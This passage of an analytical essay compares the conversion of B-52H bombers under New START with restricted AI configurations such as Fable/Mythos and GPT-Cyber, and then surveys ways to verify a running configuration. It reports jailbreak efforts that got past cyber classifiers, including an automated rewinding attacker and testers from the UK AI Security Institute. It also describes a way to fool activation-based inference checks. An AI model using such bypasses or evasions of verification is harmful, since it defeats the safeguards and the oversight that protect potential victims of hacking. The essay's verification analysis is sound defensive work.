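The United States also offered a cabinet-level written declaration that it did not intend to restore the bombers' nuclear role. The Russians called the American offers "a step in the right direction" and asked for additional measures, but by May 2019, according to Podvig, the declaration was no longer on offer. American officials meanwhile treated the limits as met. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, testified in September 2018 that both countries had confirmed compliance with them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Status of U.S.–Russia Arms Control Efforts* (2020).

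Podvig judged the conversions to be "in perfect compliance with the letter of the agreement", although he thought Russia had a point. His judgment seems about right, because the treaty required the converting country to demonstrate an ambiguous procedure but did not say that the demonstration had to be convincing. The two governments were also arguing about different claims. The United States could show that certain parts were missing, and it had a decent answer to whether they would stay missing. Russia wanted to know that a B-52H could not use a nuclear weapon without those parts, which it could not learn by looking at the aircraft.

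In the same letter, Moscow argued that several of its own new nuclear weapons fell outside the treaty, and TWZ suspects that it complained about the bombers to distract from possible violations of its own. But its description of the modifications matches what independent experts expected. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, later called the talks on the bombers "quite thorough and professional" (TASS, *Russia assumes US will continue nuclear escalation, to plan accordingly*, 2024).

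Inspectors might have narrowed the gap with an electrical test, connecting a meter at each weapon station and watching for an arming signal while an American crew worked the controls. But the absence of a signal would have shown only that none was sent with the switches in the positions tested. The inspectors might also have learned something about the 46 bombers that still had the equipment, which the United States presumably wanted to avoid. Scappatura and Tanter expect the same conflict in any future agreement that depends on checking electronics, because the inspecting side needs at least a general understanding of how the equipment works and the other side wants to keep that secret.

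### Reconversion

The Air Force estimates that it could restore the nuclear role of about 30 B-52Hs for $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*), or about $150,000 per aircraft. In 1982 it expected to pay more than twice that amount, without adjusting for inflation, to put strakelets on a single B-52H.

Brian Knight, an official in the B-52 programme office, said of the work that "we know how to do it and it's relatively easy". A few weeks earlier, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, had objected that it would cost "a great deal of money". The cost estimate may leave out items such as crew training and nuclear certification, the process by which the Air Force approves an aircraft for nuclear weapons. But even a full cost ten times higher would hardly stop a government that wanted the bombers.

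In June 2024 both houses of Congress adopted amendments that would have required the Air Force to reconvert the aircraft. The final law, which President Biden signed that December, only permits reconversion. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter 2026) explains that under Section 1626 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, the Air Force would have to start making bombers available for nuclear certification within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. The act does not specify whether this includes the ten aircraft in storage.

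New START expired on 5 February 2026. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* reports that Global Strike Command declared soon afterwards that it could make its entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable "if directed by the President". In April, Gebara (2026), a senior Air Force general responsible for nuclear matters, testified to Congress. The testimony, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, describes new engines, radar and communications for the B-52 but does not mention reconversion. No reconversion order seems to have become public since then. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because Global Strike Command also told TWZ that it would not comment on its force posture.

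Reconversion would increase the force's nuclear firepower by less than it increases the number of nuclear-capable aircraft. A B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the 46 nuclear-capable bombers have room for 920, and 76 would have room for 1,520. But Scappatura and Tanter put the number of missiles assigned to the force at about 500, which the existing nuclear bombers could carry, and the B-52 currently has no other nuclear weapon. With 30 more bombers, the Air Force could spread the missiles over more aircraft and better withstand the loss of some. The extra bombers would matter more if it later bought a larger number of the replacement missile, which is now in flight tests.

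### Three other ways to change a role

The United States ended the nuclear role of its entire B-1B fleet. It had stopped equipping the bombers with nuclear weapons well before it altered them, but they still counted under the first START treaty because they had not been through the conversion procedure. Between about 2007 and 2011, workers welded metal sleeves into attachment points on the fuselage so that the pylons for nuclear cruise missiles no longer fitted. They also removed the weapons-bay cable connectors that only nuclear weapons used.

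The connectors resemble those in the B-52H, but the sleeves are better evidence because inspectors can see, without an American explaining a circuit, that a pylon won't fit into a blocked attachment point. A determined owner could still cut the sleeves out, though this would take longer than uncapping a wire.

The New START protocol has a special statement on the B-1B that provides for an exhibition and later inspections to confirm that a converted aircraft "remains incapable of employing nuclear armaments". Scappatura and Tanter presume that the same provisions applied to the B-52H, but the clause they quote concerns a country that converts *all* its bombers of another type, and the United States converted only some of its B-52Hs. This matters in practice because once no nuclear B-1Bs remain, the Air Force has no reason to keep crews, spare parts or maintenance teams for them, and any such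 equipment at a B-1B base would look suspicious. It would not look suspicious at Barksdale, where nuclear and conventional B-52Hs share a base.

START II would have relied much more on how a country used its bombers. The United States and Russia signed this treaty in January 1993, but it never entered into force. Article IV would have let each side "reorient" up to 100 bombers to a conventional role without a conversion procedure. The owner would have had to base these bombers apart from its nuclear bombers, keep nuclear weapons for bombers at least 100 kilometres away from them, and exclude their crews from nuclear training. The reoriented bombers would also have had to differ from the nuclear ones in a way that satellites and inspectors could see. The owner could have returned a bomber to the nuclear role after giving 90 days' notice, but could not have reoriented it again.

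Inspectors could have checked much of this without understanding any electronics. The weakness was that the delay before restoring the nuclear role was mostly a legal requirement to give three months' warning. An owner that broke the rules could have restored the role about as fast as it could move the weapons and retrain the crews. The treaty never took effect, so nobody found out how well the other side could have monitored training.

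India bought Mirage 2000s from France in the 1980s as conventional fighters and later adapted some of them to carry an Indian nuclear bomb. The Indian government has published very little about this work, but it seems to have lasted from the late 1980s to about the mid-1990s. Some of that time must have gone into the bomb itself and into keeping the project secret, so these dates don't show how long it took to adapt the aircraft. Still, the engineers had to fit a new weapon to an aircraft that its manufacturer had not prepared for it, and make sure the bomb would separate safely and detonate.

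A mechanic restoring a B-52H would have none of these problems. The Air Force removed parts from 41 aircraft, but it still has the drawings and procedures needed to put them back, and 46 working examples to copy. India's experience is therefore a poor guide to how long a reconversion would take, but a reasonable guide to how long a country might need to give an aircraft a nuclear role for the first time.

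### Reconversion time against detection and response

A reversible conversion can still protect the other side if it buys enough time. Suppose the owner starts to restore the role in secret. Let $t_R$ be the time until it has enough aircraft ready to make a military difference, $t_D$ the time until the other side finds out, and $t_A$ the time the other side then needs for an effective response. The conversion gives security only if

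$$t_R > t_D + t_A.$$

If restoring the role would take ten years, occasional inspections are enough. If it would take a month, the other side needs to notice the work within days and have its response ready. With some safeguards on AI models, the owner can restore a role by changing a software setting, so the restoration time $t_R$ is close to zero and no inspector could detect the change in time for the other side to respond.

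There is no published $t_R$ for the B-52H. Congress allowed nearly four years, but that is a peacetime deadline for a fleet that is also due to get new engines and radars. The original conversions are probably a better guide. The Air Force completed 41 in about a year and a half, or more than two a month, and had no particular reason to hurry. At $150,000 per aircraft, the work probably takes days or weeks. Certification would add time, although a government in a crisis might shorten it.

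Two B-52Hs have returned to service from long-term storage, after restorations that took 19 and 22 months. One of them had never been converted and came back nuclear-capable. Getting any of the ten converted bombers still in storage ready to fly would therefore take far longer than replacing its missing switch.

How fast Russia could have detected a reconversion depended on inspections. As an illustration, suppose that inspectors may open up three of the 30 active converted bombers, chosen at random, and that the United States has secretly restored ten of them. The chance of finding at least one is

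$$1-\frac{\binom{20}{3}}{\binom{30}{3}} = 1-\frac{1140}{4060} \approx 0.72.$$

If the owner has restored only three aircraft, the chance falls to 28 per cent. This assumes that it cannot hide the restored aircraft or put the plates back before the inspectors arrive. Under those conditions, a few visits a year would probably have exposed a reconversion of the whole fleet before it was finished, but could easily have missed a handful of aircraft. A handful would have mattered little next to the 46 bombers that were nuclear-capable anyway. So the American reply was fairly good while inspections lasted, at least against a large reconversion. It is harder to say whether Russia would also have had time to respond. It could have put more warheads on its existing missiles, so it would not have needed to build bombers.

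Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. The State Department (2025) says that on 28 February 2023 Russia also stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required, including those on conversions. The United States then took reciprocal measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Putin's September 2025 offer to keep to the numerical limits for another year did not cover inspections. RFE/RL reported that two weeks after the treaty expired, a senior State Department official denied that there was even an informal agreement to observe its limits.

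Russia therefore has to rely on satellites, photographs, other intelligence and what Washington chooses to announce. Fins reappearing on a bomber that had lost them would suggest that the Air Force had restored its nuclear role. But the United States no longer has a treaty obligation to put them back, and Scappatura and Tanter warned in 2024 that it might also remove the visible serial numbers. The Air Force could now plausibly restore a bomber's nuclear role before anyone outside noticed, in which case $t_D$ alone would exceed $t_R$ and the conversion would fail the test.

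Russia can reduce $t_A$ by preparing its response in advance. In July 2024 Ryabkov told TASS that Moscow should get ready for an American nuclear build-up, although no decision on the B-52s had yet been made. A Russian planner who prepares this way is in effect counting the 30 converted bombers as nuclear, much as the SALT II negotiators did with cruise missiles they could not tell apart.

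## What separates a restricted AI configuration from an ordinary one

American mechanics converted B-52Hs by changing only a few parts between the crew and the weapon. An AI service also has parts between the user and the model. A developer can give some customers a restricted capability by changing only those parts, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, or by retraining the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

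### The parts of an AI service

Suppose a customer asks a model in the developer's data centre for an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it. The request goes through roughly these steps, though the order varies between services:

1. The service looks up the customer's *user permissions*, which determine the models and settings that the account may use.
2. It adds *system instructions*, a text in which the operator tells the model how to behave.
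3. The computer runs the whole text through the model's *weights*, plus any *add-on weights* that the operator has loaded.
4. *Safeguard classifiers* check the conversation for signs of a restricted request.
5. If a classifier fires, *routing* software passes the request to another model or returns a refusal.
6. If the model does answer, it may use *tools* to search the web, run commands or operate a computer.

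Add-on weights can be very small. A model's weights come in large tables of numbers, and a common method called low-rank adaptation trains two narrow tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change to a large one, $\Delta W = BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. An operator can quickly load or unload a file containing these two tables, so this kind of fine-tuning is almost as easy to switch on and off as a software setting.

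A change of role can affect any of these parts, but some matter more than others. System instructions seem to have a modest effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that, in tests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9 per cent of harmful requests without system instructions and to 98.5 per cent with those of Anthropic's chat website. Tools are a poor sign of a role because hackers and ordinary programmers need much the same ones. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a developer page for its restricted cybersecurity models, lists web search, a command shell and control of a computer, which are all useful for ordinary software work too. Removing the tools would slow an attacker, but the attacker could still copy an exploit the model had written and run it by hand.

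### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same weights

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable for general use and Mythos for a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic states in the system card that Fable has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", with additional safeguards, but outsiders cannot compare the two sets of weights to check this.

Fable's cyber safeguard works in two stages. First, a simple detector called a *probe* reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output, for all traffic. If the probe detects something suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks it. The probe has to fit the particular model, since Anthropic trained a different one for a similar safeguard on Claude Opus 4.8, but it only reads the activations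 and does not change them.

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. If $s(x)$ is the risk estimate for the conversation $x$ and $\tau$ the threshold for blocking, the version in the apps works roughly like this:

$$\text{Fable}(x)=\begin{cases} f(x;W) & \text{if } s(x)<\tau,\\ f(x;W_{\text{Opus}}) & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

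For approved cyber users, Mythos returns $f(x;W)$ in both cases. The two services therefore share their main weights, but they use different weights to answer a hacking request.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that under 5 per cent of Fable sessions involve any fallback, and that in the rest Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos. The safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (the use of a model's answers to train a rival), and Anthropic can lift them separately. It lifted the cyber safeguards for the first Mythos users, and a planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Anthropic calls the biologists' version "Fable 5" in one paragraph of the announcement and "Mythos 5" in another, so even the developer's names do not reliably identify a configuration.

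### What the classifiers block

The most detailed published test uses ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has up to 300 turns to develop an exploit for each flaw, and automatic checks award up to 16 points for progress. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 points in a single uninterrupted attempt and gained full control on more than half of the flaws. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average.

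Twenty-seven turns is a fairly long time for the stronger model to work on an exploit. Those turns may have been mostly preparation, because Anthropic also reports that Fable made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked requests outright. Still, the delay means that the classifiers often recognise an attack by how it develops, so a single test question might not trigger them.

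A user who falls back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 loses most of the ability to build exploits but little of the ability to reproduce known flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. On CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 per cent. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards.

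These figures don't cover users who try to get past the classifiers. To test that, Anthropic built an automated attacker that could run for 400 turns and rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, participants found two methods that each worked for one task and none that worked generally. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, though, and could not use highly automated attacks.

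The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success. Within a few hours its testers got Fable to answer single hacking questions, and after about two more days they sometimes got it to work through several steps of an attack. They had not reliably gotten a complete attack from it by the time Anthropic released the model. The classifiers are a strong barrier, but a skilled user may sometimes get Fable to behave partly like the Mythos configuration even if Anthropic changes nothing.

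### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the arrangement in later versions. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the two as "sharing identical model weights". Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, calls Fable and Mythos "the same underlying model".

Since version 5.1, however, Fable has allowed every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. These customers benefit from the restricted configuration but cannot ask it for whatever they like.

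According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most apps now send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but still send flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. This is probably because newer Opus models are too good at hacking. In the page's results for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scores 67.6 per cent, between Mythos 5.1 at 61.7 and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3. Approved security teams can apply for advanced cyber abilities on Opus 5.5 too, and that restricted configuration has no name of its own.

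Outsiders have already mistaken a change in routing for a change in weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that when Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm took about a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post also reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because the cyber safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to hacking.

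A further safeguard, against people using Fable to build advanced AI models, complicates the claim of identical weights. The first version of the June system card, which Willison (2026) quotes on a software blog, said this safeguard would make Fable's answers less effective without telling the user, through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". A steering vector is a set of numbers that the computer adds to the activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a family of methods that includes low-rank adaptation. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After protests, it announced within two days that it would replace the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

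Anthropic did not say which of the three methods it had used. If it used fine-tuning, Fable answered some requests with $W + \Delta W$, so its weights differed slightly from those of Mythos. A declaration that two services share their weights would therefore mean little unless it also covered add-on weights and any steering of the activations.

### OpenAI's Cyber models: altered weights

OpenAI has used both methods, loosening the safeguards around its general models for approved defenders and training separate cyber variants. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April as a version of GPT-5.4 "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities". The variant refuses less often and can take apart compiled software to look for flaws without the source code.

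GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access on sample requests. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for websites. The same model with loosened safeguards wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on the live target and tested it successfully on a local copy.

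The third variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber, came out on 10 August. OpenAI trained it from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cyber requests that each model completed. The Daybreak Blue access level removes the outer guardrails from Sol.

| Model | Outer guardrails | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On | 1.5% |
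| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not stated | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not stated | 95.0% |

When OpenAI removed Sol's guardrails, the rate rose by half a percentage point. GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate was another 93 points higher. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on these requests must therefore come from its weights rather than the guardrails.

The guardrails may still be effective. They stopped about a quarter of the requests that Sol would otherwise have completed ($1 - 1.5/2.0$), but Sol refused so many on its own that few were left to stop. The guardrails might block many requests if OpenAI put them in front of GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it does not report having tried this.

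OpenAI also designed the test itself, and the announcement doesn't give the number of requests. Because the test was meant to measure refusals, OpenAI presumably picked requests that Sol tends to refuse. The 2.0 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of Sol's general usefulness to a security team.

Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 lists what may be a later variant, "GPT-6 Cyber", with a score of 61 per cent on CyScenarioBench. That score isn't comparable with Anthropic's because each company's models had different tasks. The entry has no information on how OpenAI made the model. The name suggests another fine-tuned variant, but OpenAI could equally give that name to GPT-6 with its guardrails lifted.

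A model's name is also a weak guide to its weights, because the model behind a name can change. Customers can request OpenAI's restricted model as "gpt-daybreak-red-latest", which OpenAI describes as an alias that currently points to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI can redirect the alias to a newer model without the customer changing anything.

A developer can truthfully say that "the weights are identical" about Fable and Mythos, or about Sol with and without Daybreak Blue, but not about Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was fine-tuned. OpenAI hasn't published whether it changed the main weights or trained an add-on file, but in either case somebody with access to the weights could find traces of the fine-tuning.

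### Willingness and skill

A restricted configuration can differ from an ordinary one in *willingness* (how often the model complies with a request) or in *skill* (how well it does the task when it complies). An inspector who finds that the weights have changed would want to know which of the two the change affected. Lifting a refusal exposes an ability the model already has, but training can add a new ability that stays in the weights even if the developer later restores the refusals.

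OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-Cyber was meant to be more skilled as well as more permissive.

GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far less often than Sol, but it is more skilled only at some tasks. It did better at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench at the standard 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when both had 600.

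The ExploitBench result is the most informative of these. Sol built exploits in that benchmark with Daybreak Blue access, the same setting in which it completed only 2 per cent of the advanced cyber requests. It evidently had the skill but refused nearly everything when OpenAI asked in another way, so a low completion rate is poor evidence that a model lacks the skill. OpenAI also reports that Sol finished "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. That is a large increase in skill between two general models, not cyber variants.

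Willingness and skill are hard to measure separately because a model that refuses a task also fails it. Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's better scores could come from fewer refusals or from longer reasoning, since OpenAI notes that it tends to produce more text when reasoning. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine. Finding them took considerable skill, but it is unclear whether that skill came from the fine-tuning because OpenAI does not say whether it tried the same task with Sol.

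During training, Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version of its models without safeguards, which it uses to test for dangerous abilities. In the June system card, the company said it expected this version to be about as capable as the final Mythos 5 in the areas that matter for risk, but it had not compared the two directly. If that is right, the two versions differ mainly in which requests they will carry out, even though their weights are different. An inspector therefore could not conclude from changed weights alone that someone had added an ability.

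A model's answer to a forbidden question does not prove that it has much skill. Before Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic examined a report that somebody had got the model to find vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it is specific enough for anyone with the report to check.

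Among the aircraft, GPT-5.6-Cyber looks more like a reconverted B-52H than like India's Mirages, though its training may have added some skill as well.

### Aircraft parts and their nearest counterparts

The table matches the parts of a nuclear-capable aircraft with the parts of an AI service. "Changed" means the part differs between the ordinary and the restricted configuration.

| Aircraft | Nearest AI counterpart | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | How well it matches |
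|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Base weights and the hardware that runs them | Unchanged | Weights changed | Fairly well |
| Wiring | Classifiers and routing | Changed | Probably changed, but less important | Well for Fable and Mythos only |
| Weapon | Hacking skill | Unchanged | Somewhat changed | No good counterpart |
| Release code | User permission | Changed | Changed | Poorly |
| Crew | The user, and partly the model | Different users | Different users and a more willing model | Partly |
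| Base | Data centre | Can be the same | Can be the same | No good counterpart |

Of an aircraft's features, the wiring has the closest parallel in AI configurations. Fable's routing stops the strongest model from answering hacking requests, much as the missing connectors in a converted B-52H cut the crew off from a nuclear weapon. In GPT-5.6-Cyber, however, the decisive change is in the weights, so an inspector who checked only the routing would miss it.

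The comparison between aircraft and AI models is weakest for the weapon. Mechanics can take an ASMP missile off a Mirage, lock it in a bunker and count it, but nobody can take the hacking skill out of Mythos and store it elsewhere, because it is spread through the same weights that let the model write ordinary software. An add-on file is a little like a missile, since the operator can attach and detach it. But the figures for Sol suggest that a general model already has most of the skill without one.

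User permission on an AI service covers many requests, so it is closer to assigning a squadron to the nuclear mission than to issuing a release code, which permits the use of a particular weapon. Classifiers screen each conversation separately, but they are automatic, and Mythos users work without some of them.

A model working as an agent is one of the crew's two counterparts because it plans and carries out many of the steps itself. Its trained refusals partly serve the same function as a navigator's refusal to unlock the missile. OpenAI largely removed those refusals from GPT-5.6-Cyber through training, while Anthropic left its model's weights unchanged and changed who could use the model without the cyber classifiers.

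Under START II, a bomber's base would have indicated its role. But an inspector would learn nothing about an AI model's configuration from the computers' location, because the same rack can answer a Fable customer and a Mythos customer within the same second. A developer could agree to run restricted configurations only in separate buildings, but the technology does not require this separation.

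## Checking which AI configuration is running

The same rack of computers can serve both Fable and Mythos customers, so an inspector has to check the configuration itself. If a developer declares that a service is Fable 5 with every safeguard on, the inspector could fingerprint the weights, have the chips sign a statement of what they have loaded, repeat some of the calculations, study the answers, or demand a mathematical proof. Much of the research on these methods aims to catch companies that sell access to an expensive model and quietly run a cheaper one. It therefore concentrates on the weights, which doesn't help much when two configurations share them.

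### Fingerprints of the weights and of the whole service

A cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash $H(W)$ of its weights $W$ without revealing them. An inspector can later hash the file in the data centre and compare the result with $H(W)$ to confirm that it is the declared file.

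A matching hash is strong evidence that the main file has not been fine-tuned, because even a tiny $\Delta W$ changes the hash. The hash also changes if the developer stores the same model in a more compact number format, so the declaration has to list every version in use. But an add-on file would not change the main file's hash. The inspector also needs some reason to believe that the computers are running this file.

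For Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the method fails completely. Write each service as a bundle of main weights $W$, classifiers $C$, routing $R$ and user permissions $P$:

$$\text{Fable 5} = (W, C_F, R_F, P_F), \qquad \text{Mythos 5} = (W, C_M, R_M, P_M).$$

The hash $H(W)$ depends only on $W$, so two configurations with the same $W$ have the same hash. An inspector who finds the expected hash knows that the service is running one of the two, but not which. To tell them apart, the inspector needs a hash of the whole bundle.

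| Part of the service | What the developer would have to declare | Different in Fable 5 and Mythos 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Main weights | A hash of every version in use | No |
| Add-on weights and steering | A hash of each, or a statement that there are none | Apparently not |
| System instructions | The full text | Possibly |
| Classifiers | Their weights and the thresholds for blocking | Yes |
| Routing | The program, and a hash of the fallback model's weights | Yes |
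| User permissions | The rule for granting them, and a dated list of exempt accounts | Yes |

The developer can hash each part separately and then hash the list of hashes. It can then show an inspector one part, such as the routing program, and keep the others private, because the inspector can recalculate the overall hash from that part and the hashes of the others. The permissions list is the awkward part because it changes whenever a customer joins or leaves. The developer would have to publish a new hash after each change, and the inspector would have to check that the additions follow the rule.

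*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a fairly thorough recent proposal, has the provider commit to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It excludes external classifiers unless the provider commits to them as a separate model. This makes sense for a customer who fears getting a cheaper model, but an arms control inspector would have to insist on including the classifiers because they are a decisive part of the configuration.

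### Attestation by the chip

A Russian inspector at Deveselu would have needed a way to know that nobody loaded different software after the visit. Attestation could provide this for an AI service:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a matching key for checking signatures.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and keeps the results where the software cannot alter them.
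3. The inspector sends a fresh random number, so that the machine cannot answer with an old statement.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes, and the inspector compares the hashes with the declaration.

The inspector can repeat the last two steps every few minutes without travelling. A developer can also make the machine's work depend on the result. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a scheme for this that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025 and called "just a sketch". In it, a server releases keys only to a machine whose start-up measurements match.

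Attestation can distinguish Fable from Mythos if it covers the classifiers and routing as well as the weights. Fable's probe reads the model's activations, so it probably runs on the same machines as the model. The second classifier and the permissions database could be on other machines, which would then need to sign statements too. If the attested program looks up each customer in an outside database, the signature proves that the program follows the entries, but not that the entries are right.

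All of this depends on the signing key staying secret. According to noze, NVIDIA's document on the protected mode of its H100 chip excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the guarantee. That may be acceptable for a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but in arms control the inspected party owns the building and can take a chip to a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

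The inspecting country also has to trust whoever made the chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND think tank, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. A Chinese inspector, for instance, would rely on an American company's keys. Song adds that such protocols work only with particular GPUs, not with Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium.

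### Re-running a sample of requests

Inspectors can avoid relying on the developer's chips by repeating some of the computation themselves. The developer logs every request, answer and setting, and the inspectors choose a sample and rerun it through the declared model on hardware they trust. If computers calculated exactly, the new answers would be identical to the logged ones.

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. On a machine that keeps eight digits, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, because the sum in brackets needs nine digits. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. An AI chip adds up huge numbers of values in an order that depends partly on how many other customers it is serving. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses next, and everything after that word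 may change too. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment that ran the same input through one model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most probable next token (a word or part of one).

Engineers can remove this noise by fixing the order of the additions, but only if model, software and type of chip all stay the same. *DiFR* offers a method that tolerates the noise. A model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. If the developer and the inspector share the seed that generates the random numbers, the inspector can calculate which token the declared model should have picked:

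$$\hat t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i).$$

If the log contains a different token $t^*$, the inspector measures how far it fell short:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

A small $\delta$ means a near tie that rounding could have tipped, while a large one means that the declared model would be very unlikely to have chosen that token. The inspector can have the model process the finished answer all at once, which is several times faster than generating it again token by token.

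Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers in their weights). They generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. Some configurations were honest but ran on different chips or software, and others had a deliberate fault. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the honest one. A subtler fault, storing the model's short-term memory in 8-bit numbers, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, pooling honest runs from two types of chip made the baseline so noisy that the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

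The faults either save money or arise by accident, and none was a fine-tune for a new skill. A fine-tune that removes refusals should produce large differences on hacking requests but possibly very few on ordinary requests.

Alternatively, the provider can save traces of the calculation itself. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, record the largest activations in the model's last layer and compress them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recalculates the activations and compares them with the saved record. The method made no errors in their tests, which included changed models and altered system prompts, but slight fine-tunes and small prompt changes are much harder to detect. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used the method while training a model on strangers' computers. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, and the strangers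 could not predict which answers the project would check.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that saved activations prove that a model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. This matters for restricted configurations. A developer could take an exploit from a fine-tuned hacking model, run the finished text through the declared model, and pass the check with the activations saved from that second run. A shared seed makes this trick much harder, because the declared model would have picked different tokens.

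Neither method distinguishes Fable from Mythos if the inspector re-runs only the main model, $W$. When Mythos writes an exploit, $W$ generates it, so every token matches. The inspector has to re-run the whole declared service, starting with the classifiers. If the classifiers flag a conversation that $W$ went on to answer, the declaration is false. A Mythos session about spreadsheets would not reveal a false declaration, because Fable would have handled it the same way. Rounding can affect the classifiers too, so a conversation very close to the threshold is not good evidence either way.

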